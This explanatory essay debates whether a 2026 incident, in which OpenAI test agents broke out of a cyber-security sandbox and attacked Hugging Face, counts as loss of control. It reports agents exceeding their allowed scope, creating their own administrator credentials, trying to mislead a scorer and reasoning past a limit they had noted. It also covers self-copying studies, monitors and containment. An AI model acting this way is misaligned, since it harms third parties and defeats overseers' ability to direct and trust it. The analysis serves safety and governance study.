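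Real attempts may also be only partly blocked. In AISI's test, the maintainer rejected the malicious code, so the attack failed, but the agent had already created false accounts and sent messages to real people. An attempt is safely blocked only if the boundary stops it before it changes anything outside.

In the third case, the firewall has a gap and the agent gets through. If it alters something at the other end, every version of the criterion counts this as a loss of control. If it only copies a confidential document, the definition in *The Missing Boundary* is hard to apply, because reading a document need not change anything. Ying and colleagues presumably mean to include such copying, since they list access to resources outside the task's authority as one form of loss of control. Qu and colleagues explicitly count unauthorised reading of sensitive material as well as unauthorised changes.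 Any workable version has to do something similar, because the agents at Hugging Face mostly read and copied.

### Who sets the limits when instructions are vague

The three cases are fairly easy to judge because the firm stated its limits, which most users don't do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 143 out-of-scope actions that three commercial coding agents proposed. Of these, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agents' tools had returned. In one example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of job tickets, and the agent proposed deleting another person's files. The answer key did not allow this, but the request had not specified whose files to delete. When the researchers added the missing rules and ran the tasks again,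 none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

It would be odd to say that a user lost control of an agent because it broke a rule that existed only in an answer key. But a list of everything an agent may do would be endless. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) needs a rule even for marking an email as read, which an agent may do only if it has also done something else with the message, such as replying or archiving it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) recommends the more modest step of naming the exact file or system the agent should work on.

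AISI had the same difficulty. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI judged their actions against the limits it had intended. It had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told these limits, and people would expect the same of a human contractor. But an operator who can define the scope after an agent acts may blame the agent for the operator's own omission, or retroactively approve an embarrassing action.

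A fairer rule would count the limits the operator stated or built in beforehand and treat other people's systems as off limits by default. It would treat anything else as an unclear instruction. Hugging Face is a clear case under this rule, and Bouke quotes the independent investigation's finding that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope".

### Ordinary faults and false alarms

The main objection is that the criterion covers too much. An old-fashioned backup script that deletes the wrong files because of a mistyped folder name meets all three conditions in *The Missing Boundary*, but most people would call that a bug. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) accepts that a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails is technically a loss of control, and quotes a policy specialist who says that the term covers a "very wide spectrum". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026)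 reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, because those cases need a different and more urgent response. If the term is also used for minor incidents, people may receive so many serious-sounding alarms that they stop reading them.

Dramatic language may also benefit the companies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. Newton doubts that this benefit outweighs the harm of admitting that a model might attack other companies.

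Defenders of the strict criterion can reply that whether control failed and how badly it failed are separate questions. Doctors call both a cracked finger and a broken spine fractures. *The Loss of Control Playbook* has a category called "deviation" for events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. The wrong-spreadsheet case would go there. This reply works only if somebody has enough information to judge how serious the event was, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that public accounts often have too little detail to make that easy.

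Grading answers only part of the objection. The firm can still monitor, correct and switch off the agent after it deletes the spreadsheet. By the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, the firm still has control, although one of its limits on the agent has failed. "Scope breach" would be a more accurate name for the deletion.

A breach is a good reason to stop a run and investigate, whether or not it is called a loss of control. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Another alarm would probably have made little difference without a rule requiring the run to stop until someone with authority over it had investigated.

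## The view that control is lost only when it cannot be regained

Many researchers use "loss of control" only for cases where people cannot bring an AI system back under control, or can do so only by making enormous sacrifices. It seems odd, for example, to say that a firm lost control of its agent if it restored a deleted spreadsheet from a backup within five minutes. By the researchers' standard, the attack on Hugging Face was a serious accident, and there is no known case of a loss of control.

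### The Safety Report's definition and its three factors

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly ...". They treat unintended behavior in present-day systems separately, as a problem of reliability.

The 2025 edition had a slightly different condition, "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that this left unclear whether a case would count if people could recover, but only with great difficulty and expense. It would count under the 2026 wording, although the new edition gives no figure for "extremely costly".

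Bengio and colleagues examine three factors that would all have to be present:

- Capability: the system can do enough to undermine human control. The relevant abilities include long-term planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight, recognising a test and copying itself to other computers.
- Propensity: the system tends to use those abilities harmfully. Training may have given it goals that its developers did not intend, or somebody may have instructed it to undermine control.
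- Opportunity: people have deployed the system where it has, or can gain, the access to cause harm.

An agent that runs a vending machine with a capped payment card could be brilliant and malicious and still do little harm, because it would lack the opportunity. A well-behaved agent in charge of a power grid would have plenty of opportunity to do harm but no tendency to do so.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time fell short on capability, because agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. That part of the assessment is out of date since the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents worked towards shared aims for days and found another route to the internet when staff closed one. The judgement on self-copying may have held up better. The evidence in February was a laboratory study in which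 a model copied what it took to be its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new server.

### The European wording

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, has a definition of loss of control that is much easier to meet. It covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The "or" suggests that losing any one of these abilities is enough, and the sentence doesn't require the loss to last. The Code lists irreversibility only as a "contributing" characteristic that systemic risks may have, not an essential one.

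Stix and colleagues say this definition arguably covers things that already happen. If a model cheats to get a high score on a test, its user can't reliably direct it to do the task. They say the same of a coding agent that deleted a company's database against explicit instructions. Neither would count as a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, since people could easily regain it.

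Their reading is fair to the sentence but less fair to the Code as a whole. The sentence comes from a list of systemic risks, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One model cheating on one test would hardly qualify. The Code also defines a type of risk that developers should assess in advance, so it was never a very good tool for deciding whether a particular event was a loss of control. (Rules on which incidents a developer must report are a separate matter.)

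### Misbehaving or rogue

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, instead distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves from a true "rogue AI", according to Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident* in Astral Codex Ten. A rogue AI has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Under this distinction, the July attack was a case of misbehavior.

This test has a practical advantage, because investigators can at least try to find out where a model's weights are. They can only guess how hard it would be to regain control until somebody has done it. But a model that has escaped isn't necessarily impossible to recover. If it copied itself to one rented server at a known address, the hosting company could switch it off the same day. Agents that never left their developer's own computers but took them over might be much harder to remove.

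People who agree on the facts of an incident may still disagree about whether control was lost. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls this incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", but also explains that the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so somebody could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. Under Hammond's definition, control was not lost, because it could still have been regained in this way.

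### Hugging Face under the three definitions

The attack came closer to meeting the first of the two conditions in the Safety Report's definition than the second. Nobody at OpenAI was supervising the agents in any useful sense during the attack, but the company could still have ended the runs, and Hugging Face's staff could shut the agents out.

On the public evidence, the attack clearly fails the second condition. OpenAI's responders understood what was happening on 19 July and began stopping the test runs within hours. By the end of the month, according to Fortune (2026), the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model. In August OpenAI said that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold and that the work on security had come "at significant cost". Most of that money and delay went towards preventing another attack, and stopping this one cost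 little.

All three of the Safety Report's factors were present to some degree. The agents could plan, find new flaws in software and hide things from automated checks. They had unintended internet access and were inside a company that develops AI, which Bengio and colleagues name as a sensitive environment. Propensity is harder to judge. Alexander asks whether the agents would have resisted being switched off if that threatened their score on the test. Platformer reports that some of OpenAI's agents volunteered to end their own runs early for the benefit of the group. A system trying to ensure its own survival would not do this, but a group trying to continue might if it regarded its members as expendable.

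The attack comes close to counting as a loss of control under the European wording. Hundreds of agents pursued aims that OpenAI had not given them, so the company could not reliably direct them, even though it could still shut them down. It is doubtful whether the attack also had the wider impact that makes a risk systemic.

Under Hammond's definition the answer is no, provided that the weights stayed where OpenAI left them.

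### Why keep the term for the worst cases

The best argument for the narrow definition is that a disaster people can't recover from is a different kind of problem from an accident they can repair. After a repairable accident, engineers find the cause, fix it and try again, and most of what they know about safety comes from doing this many times. If people can't regain control, the safeguards have to work the first time. That calls for limits on which systems companies build and where they deploy them, because even a good incident-response team, which is mostly what a company needs for accidents, would be too late to help.

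Using "loss of control" for both recoverable accidents and events where control cannot be regained might suggest that a company which handles the first well is also ready for the second. According to a July article in Fortune (2026), OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it, but a model that nobody could find or shut off would be "a different, and more difficult, problem entirely". When Scientific American asked the computer security expert Alan Woodward whether the agent had really been running amok, he said no. OpenAI's August summary also uses the term in the narrower sense when it describes models reaching a level of capability that could allow for "real loss of control".

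Stix and colleagues add that a vague definition could lead people to dismiss the subject as remote and speculative, and could make early warning signs harder to recognise.

One weakness of the argument is that the Safety Report's definition counts control as lost when regaining it would be "extremely costly" as well as when it would be impossible, and cost is a matter of degree. A recovery that costs a billion dollars is worse than one that costs a million, but it is hard to see where the difference becomes one of kind.

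The wording is also a problem. People can regain only what they have lost, so a definition that refers to regaining control seems to imply that the loss came first. Stix and colleagues looked at other industries and found that in aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has deviated from its intended flight path. A pilot who recovers from a spin and lands safely still lost control for a while. "Irrecoverable loss of control" would be a more exact name for what Bengio and colleagues describe. Their choice is reasonable for a report about extreme risks, but that doesn't mean people who use the phrase for lesser events are misusing it.

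### Recognising the line too late

The more serious objection is practical. People cannot observe that control is impossible to regain, only that their attempts so far have failed, and many attempts may have to fail before they conclude that nothing will work. A government that waited for proof would act too late to do anything useful.

A capable system might also conceal the evidence. OpenAI has regained control only if no copy of the model survives and no agents are still running unnoticed. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a post published after the attack, argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate this, because it failed to notice the escape for days. The post concedes that a hidden copy "doesn't seem all that likely".

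Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel making much the same argument with more evidence available. METR's investigation did not cover the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI has published little about it. Patel says the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting rogue deployment or copied their own weights out. He doubts that they did, "because we'd see the fires from space by now".

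Patel's reassurance is reasonable for the July agents, which were easy to notice. They posted tens of thousands of messages and crashed the server they depended on. The reassurance would be much weaker for a patient system with a reason to stay quiet, which is the kind of system the narrow definition is about.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks people may not have long to prepare. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". According to Platformer, Cotra expected in late August that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company. This is a personal forecast, and agents able to do this might not do it. But if the forecast is roughly right, the first event that fits the narrow definition could come very soon after the first clear warning.

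Defenders of the definition could reply that it is meant for planning, and that nobody has to wait until an event meets it. Developers can measure capability, propensity and opportunity beforehand and act when all three are worrying. This is right in principle, but Bengio and colleagues admit that it is difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before safeguards should become mandatory. Even if experts agreed on thresholds, it would be hard to tell when a model had crossed them, because capabilities may combine in ways that nobody yet understands.

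A scale with several steps might help, since people could respond to a lower step while they still had time. Apollo Research and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, have each proposed one.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues divide events into three degrees. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people eventually contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction.

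These degrees come from a chart with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already begun. It does not include how hard it is to undo the damage.

To fill the chart, the researchers read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They picked out passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome, then kept the 40 scenarios whose outcome fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cyber-security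 incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

The researchers placed each scenario on the severity axis by its estimated damage in dollars. They used the same estimate for persistence because they had no separate way to calculate it. They acknowledge that severity and persistence aren't always equivalent but think they are close enough for these scenarios. As a result, every point falls on the same diagonal line, and the chart can't show an event that was severe but brief, or mild but very hard to stop.

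The units are also arbitrary, as the researchers say themselves. They set $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100, and spaced the values between them logarithmically:

position = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is damage of about $1.4 billion, which is at 62 on the chart. An event that cost one hundredth as much, $14 million, would be at 48 and would look almost half as bad as extinction. If the scale started at $1,000 instead of $1, the boundary would be at 52, even though the events would be the same. Readers can therefore learn much more from the dollar figures than from the positions.

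The $1.4 billion boundary is based on thresholds that the US Department of Homeland Security set in 2011 for events of national importance. The threshold for a cyber-attack on data was $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyber-attacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, so using that one instead would have made the boundary one-tenth as high. Stix and colleagues found no accepted figure for the upper boundary, and they describe theirs as illustrative.

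On this scale the Hugging Face attack was almost certainly a Deviation. Nobody has published a total cost, but the known damage consists of rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, copied code and a handful of datasets. The damage was limited partly because the agents were cautious. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was only a simulation. Only the delay to OpenAI's research, if that counts as damage, might raise the total a great deal, because a long pause in a leading company's largest training run could easily cost more than all the repairs.

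But the deleted spreadsheet is also a Deviation, as is every other incident that causes less than $1.4 billion in damage. None of the 12 scenarios is a Deviation, since even the least damaging would cost about $30 billion, so Stix and colleagues had no examples with which to divide that category further. Their scale is useful for comparing catastrophes but offers almost no guidance on the events that have actually happened, and an early warning would have to come from those events.

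### IST's warning levels

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts first agree on the signs that would precede a threat, called indicators, and then watch for documented instances of those signs, called indications.

They propose seven indicators, including scheming, deception and manipulation. Self-preserving behaviour means acting to avoid shutdown or correction, and unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining access, data or other resources beyond permitted limits. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing the wrong objective in a new situation. The last indicator, drift, is a gradual weakening of a model's alignment while it is in use.

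Their definition of loss of control itself is almost as demanding as the Safety Report's. The operator must no longer be able to "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. But the warning levels begin long before that:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production (real use), or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
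| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system or context |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

The scale also includes a threshold of reversibility. Above it, people can no longer restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures.

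In February IST declined to say which level the world had reached. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents at Level 2:

- The attack on Hugging Face, in which IST found unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation.
- A set of intrusions that Anthropic discovered when it reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them Claude had reached the open internet, and it gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The instructions had said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. IST found unauthorised resource acquisition.
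- AISI's cyber-security test. In the agent's campaign against a software maintainer, IST found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation, and it considered this the most concerning of the three.

IST says it chose Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from test environments to real systems, and because all three incidents showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. It also notes that the incidents shared three conditions: developers or testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some way to reach the internet.

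Level 2 looks too low by the wording of IST's own scale. Two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, and IST found two at Hugging Face and three in AISI's test. Several incidents with a consistent pattern would also mean Level 3, and IST effectively describes such a pattern when it explains why it grouped these incidents. Some conditions for Level 4 may also apply, because OpenAI's agents caused measurable harm and METR later found that some had tried to plant false entries to mislead a scorer.

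One defence of the lower placement is that Level 4 begins with "widespread production incidents". If that condition is necessary, three incidents that all began in tests with weakened safeguards do not meet it. IST also wrote before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports on 26 August. But the scale doesn't make clear which conditions are sufficient alone and which must occur together, and a reader who takes them as alternatives could put the same attack at Level 2, 3 or 4.

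Part of the confusion comes from using one scale to rate both the general situation and individual incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare their levels to the UK's terrorism threat levels, which describe how dangerous the general situation is. Several of the conditions, such as "isolated" and "widespread", make sense only for the general situation, since no single attack can be widespread in this sense. But in August IST used the levels to grade individual incidents.

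Level 2 was not a new description of the general situation. The February paper had already reported that all seven indicators had appeared in production as well as in research, which rules out Level 1. If the world was at Level 2 in February and remained there after the attack on Hugging Face, either the attack changed little or the levels are too broad to show the change. The second explanation seems more likely. Still, IST's scale has one clear advantage over Apollo's, because it can distinguish a single odd failure from a recurring pattern before the damage is large.

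### Where the verdicts differ

| Definition or scale | Verdict on Hugging Face | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Not a loss of control | A surviving copy of the model that nobody could find or stop |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably a loss of control, if the effects were wide enough | A finding that the effects on the EU market were too small |
| Hammond | Misbehaving, not rogue | Proof that the weights had left OpenAI's servers and the model was evading control |
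| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Total damage above about $1.4 billion |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Level 2, though its wording suggests Level 3 | A rule on which conditions must occur together |

Much of the disagreement is about timing, so someone could accept both conclusions without contradiction. The European wording applies to the attack, when OpenAI's agents were not doing what the company had asked, and the Safety Report's wording applies to the period afterwards, when the company shut them down.

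Neither definition fits well with the days from 8 to 13 July, when OpenAI could have regained control with almost no effort but nobody there knew it needed to.

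## The view that the developer failed and no machine went rogue

OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks this happened because OpenAI ran a dangerous test and did not watch it properly. She and others regard the July attack as an engineering failure. They object to headlines about agents "going rogue" because these draw attention away from the people who set up the test.

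### Neglected engineering practice

Khlaaf is a former OpenAI safety engineer who has also audited nuclear power plants. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argues that OpenAI trained its models to attack computer systems and to collaborate, and gave them an impossible task and the tools to break out. She says a typical safety engineer would not call the test environment a sandbox. A security researcher whose self-copying program escaped from a test like this would be in a lot of trouble.

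Khlaaf also does not accept the agents' messages as evidence of intent. Their talk of sacrificing themselves for the group could imitate hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, and investigators would need to see the training data and the rewards to find out.

OpenAI's own experiments support her on the engineering. After the incident, OpenAI gave a model the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding agent, then tested how often the model attacked systems outside the ExploitGym task. It did so less than 1% as often as it did under the lighter instructions that OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary and come from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe, but they suggest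 that protections OpenAI already had might have prevented most of the damage.

Khlaaf goes too far when she says there was no monitoring, because a monitoring tool raised the alert of 27 June. This makes OpenAI's engineering look a little better and its management worse.

Other critics ask why the agents had any route out at all. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that their access to a caching proxy, a go-between that fetches and stores files, was "entirely unnecessary". Eryk Salvaggio, however, assumes in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that the agents had to fetch software packages to do the test. Even if they did, testers could have copied a fixed set into the sandbox beforehand. One researcher told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to "air gap" the test, or cut it off from the outside world, but admitted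 not knowing the details of the setup.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers "still don't know how to prevent it" (Toner, 2026). This seems to contradict Khlaaf's claim that basic practice would have prevented it. The two may have different problems in mind. Nobody knows how to train a capable model that will reliably never attempt such an attack, but engineers have known for decades how to disconnect a computer from a network. Khlaaf has the better argument about tests of this kind, while Toner's point matters more for agents whose work requires a connection.

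### The decision to switch off safeguards

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, attributes the failure to a choice. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026) quotes him, via AP News, as saying, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." That is true, but there are good reasons to switch them off in a capability test. OpenAI's mistake was to remove the inner protections without making sure the outer ones would hold.

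Cools also says that the AI "followed specific instructions". That claim is harder to accept, because the instructions were to attack a given piece of software through one specified flaw. Hugging Face's servers were not part of the task. The agents pursued the goal in their instructions and ignored the limits.

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport makes a similar argument. He says systems built for ExploitGym are designed to get around internet restrictions and break into servers. As evidence that models often ignore the suggested approach, he cites the test's creators, who found that agents frequently succeeded through a flaw other than the one provided. But finding another flaw in the assigned target is very different from attacking another company.

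Newport's criticism of OpenAI's "sloppiness" is better supported. The Financial Times, which Newport cites, reported that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic, that it had received a warning of a "breakaway hacking incident", and that the attack did not surprise its staff. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, thinks competition gives a company little incentive to add safety controls that its rivals lack. If so, replacing the people who ran this test would not have solved the problem.

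### How OpenAI told the story

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, is more interested in how OpenAI described the attack. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Lawfare, 2026), she observes that AI enthusiasts and people who fear AI will cause human extinction drew opposite lessons from the incident but explained it the same way, by saying that OpenAI's models are extremely good. Many security experts thought instead that OpenAI had been bad at its job. One of them, Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

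In its July post, OpenAI favoured the more flattering explanation, that the models were so capable and so determined to reach a goal that they broke out of their test. It wrote much less about how it had built that test. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," Klonick writes. The technology historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for this pattern, in which warnings about a technology help to sell it because they treat the industry's grandest claims as true. Klonick does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack.

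Klonick's main concern is that a misleading account will produce the wrong laws. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. But OpenAI could already do this, and a switch doesn't help people who don't know they need it. She would prefer independent audits of containment, mandatory incident reports and security standards for internal tests.

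People who worry about extreme risks from AI can share her criticism. Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about such risks. In The National (2026), he imagines a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. In his scenario, people would demand stronger safeguards, and nobody would admire the chemistry.

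Klonick wrote four weeks before OpenAI published its more candid technical report. In it, OpenAI says that some controls needed strengthening and that early signals could have led to an earlier response. But OpenAI also blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is difficult to defend when agents had been misusing the same service since May. It also advises other organisations to adopt more AI for defence, which it sells. Klonick's criticism still applies, though less well than it did in July.

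The available evidence may also bias accounts towards the agents. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, advises caution about METR's conclusions because its investigators did not examine how well the safeguards worked. There is also far more evidence about the agents' reasoning than about the staff's, so accounts naturally focus on the agents. This imbalance does not show whether the agents' behaviour or the staff's decisions mattered more.

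### Was it a normal accident?

All of this assumes that a more careful company would have prevented the attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) questions whether anyone can prevent such events. Its title refers to *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents even if people manage them well.

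Perrow's theory has two conditions. The first is complex interactions, in which parts of a system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see or understand. The second is tight coupling, in which one event leads to the next so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to intervene. When a system has both, small faults can combine into a large one before anyone works out what is happening.

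The July test had plenty of complex interactions between conditions that might each have been harmless alone. The agents shared a login to Artifactory, which could store files as well as supply packages, and this gave stuck agents a place to ask for help. The agents were supposed to work alone on this test, but OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, so they had a habit of answering. They also had a reason to look for help, because the 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

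However, the system did not remain incomprehensible for long. By 27 June the responders understood enough to have stopped the run.

The test mostly does not meet the condition of tight coupling. Events moved quickly among the agents, since a stolen credential on the message board was available to all of them at once. But OpenAI's staff had weeks to act, and a capability test is very easy to interrupt. Pausing one leaves nothing comparable to the heat that a nuclear reactor keeps producing after its operators shut it down. Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled.

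Calling this incident a "normal accident" therefore excuses the developer too much. The theory might fit future incidents better if companies come to depend on agents for work they cannot easily pause.

Besides relying on Perrow, the foundation argues that an accident that does little damage can be useful, and its example is the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. A Computer Emergency Response Team was announced five weeks later. It began with four part-time workers, and cooperation between such teams around the world took until about 2005 to develop. The foundation would rather build a similar capacity to respond to agents than ban categories of experiment.

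The foundation acknowledges Perrow's different conclusion, that society might redesign or abandon some technologies, but answers that the accidents may cost less than the redesign. That was probably true of the Morris worm and may be true of the attack on Hugging Face. But this argument would be a poor guide to systems whose first serious accident might be very expensive.

### A loop of commands and feedback

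STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model used by safety engineers, is a more useful way to analyse the test than asking whether the accident was inevitable. In this model, which Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, a controller keeps a system within safety limits. A related method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), looks for ways that control could fail. In both, the controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a "process model", which for a human is a set of beliefs about how the process works.

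For an agent test, the loop might run as follows:

1. The staff decide what the agents may do, based on what they believe the agents can do and tend to do.
2. They turn these decisions into commands, such as network rules, limited credentials, written instructions or an order to stop.
3. The agents work on their tasks within whatever limits these commands actually impose.
4. Records and alerts tell the staff what has happened. The staff correct their beliefs and decide again.

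A failure anywhere in this loop can cause an accident, even if every component works as designed. Under STPA, a command is unsafe if the controller fails to give it when necessary, gives it unnecessarily, gives it at the wrong time or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. OpenAI's staff did three of these things. On 27 June they gave no order to stop. In early July they suspended the cyber tests but resumed them too soon, on 7 July. On 19 July more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs.

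Commands can also fail to have the intended effect. According to OpenAI, by 19 July some agents could create new administrator credentials for themselves, so cancelling an old one would not have kept them out.

The feedback was incomplete, since no monitor read the agents' reasoning, and it did not always reach the leaders who needed it.

The staff's beliefs were probably out of date as well. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI relied on a fixed assessment of the model's intent from the start of the test. Alabi thinks testers should reassess an agent whenever it acquires a new capability during a long task. This was an outsider's inference in July, but OpenAI later published evidence that fits it. The longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message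 board.

Barrett and colleagues add two points from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed the approach. Controls tend to decay when nothing has gone wrong for a while, because people become complacent. After an accident, organisations often fix what triggered it but leave the weaknesses that allowed it. OpenAI did much the same in July when it repaired Artifactory and resumed the tests.

The analysis by Barrett and colleagues covers a single, simple loop and leaves out the effects of agents on one another. Those effects matter here because the message board connected what OpenAI believed were many separate tests, so what an agent learned in one run could help agents in others.

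This approach suits critics such as Khlaaf because it covers causes across the whole organisation, including its managers. But it also implies that OpenAI lost control, because under STAMP any breach of the safety limits is a loss of control, whoever or whatever caused it. The agent can be part of the cause, too. Barrett and colleagues' list of failures includes an AI that obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals.

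### Why the agents used the gap

Weak containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they went there. Plenty of software runs on badly protected networks without exploiting the gaps to break into another company.

Fernández-Macías (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* that the agents were being obedient. He defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals and says these systems lack it. In his view, an AI with its own goals would have questioned the absurd tasks or tried to break free, whereas these agents broke out to do better on the test they had been given. He concludes that responsibility stays with the people who define the goals.

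Fernández-Macías also proposes judging agency by whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. A few of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack, some calling it unethical. He dismisses these refusals as statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and took part in others. But people are inconsistent too, and if a refusal doesn't count when other runs go differently, it is hard to see how a system that varies between runs could ever pass.

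In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies to Buckley, a professor of cyber-security at Loughborough University, who had said that the models didn't develop their own agenda. Häggström almost entirely accepts this as a description of events, but he finds the phrase "didn't go rogue" deeply misleading. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips pursues this goal so relentlessly that it causes a catastrophe. It never acquires a new goal, so by Buckley's standard it doesn't go rogue either. People hear the phrase as reassurance, but Häggström thinks they should worry about the behaviour it describes.

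In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that the test invited hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some guardrails and may have botched the environment, but he still regards the attack as misalignment. Companies reward success in training because they want agents that finish difficult tasks, and Alexander expects this to produce agents that pursue success in ways nobody intended.

The agents' messages make it hard to treat the attack as a simple misunderstanding. In one that Cybernetic Forests reproduces from METR's report, an agent notes that attacking outside systems is beyond the intended scope, then adds, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Salvaggio quotes this to show the effect of impossible tasks, and it does support him, but it also shows that the agent had registered the limit before exceeding it. This matters even if the agent is neither conscious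 nor malicious, because a model that produces such reasoning will sometimes act on it. Experiments that vary either the model or its surroundings while holding the other fixed could show how much each contributes to the behaviour.

### Blame and loss of control

In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, the computer scientist Marija Slavkovik compared OpenAI to someone who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and, when it bites a child, protests that it is very wild. She meant that the owner is to blame. That is surely right, but the owner also lost control of the dog, and that is a large part of what the owner is to blame for.

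The Morris worm had no intentions, but Morris still lost control of it within hours. A Cornell commission found that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. Khlaaf accepts in her PBS interview that people could build AI with runaway and catastrophic effects, as they have with nuclear power, but she would attribute this to negligence rather than to the machine's intelligence.

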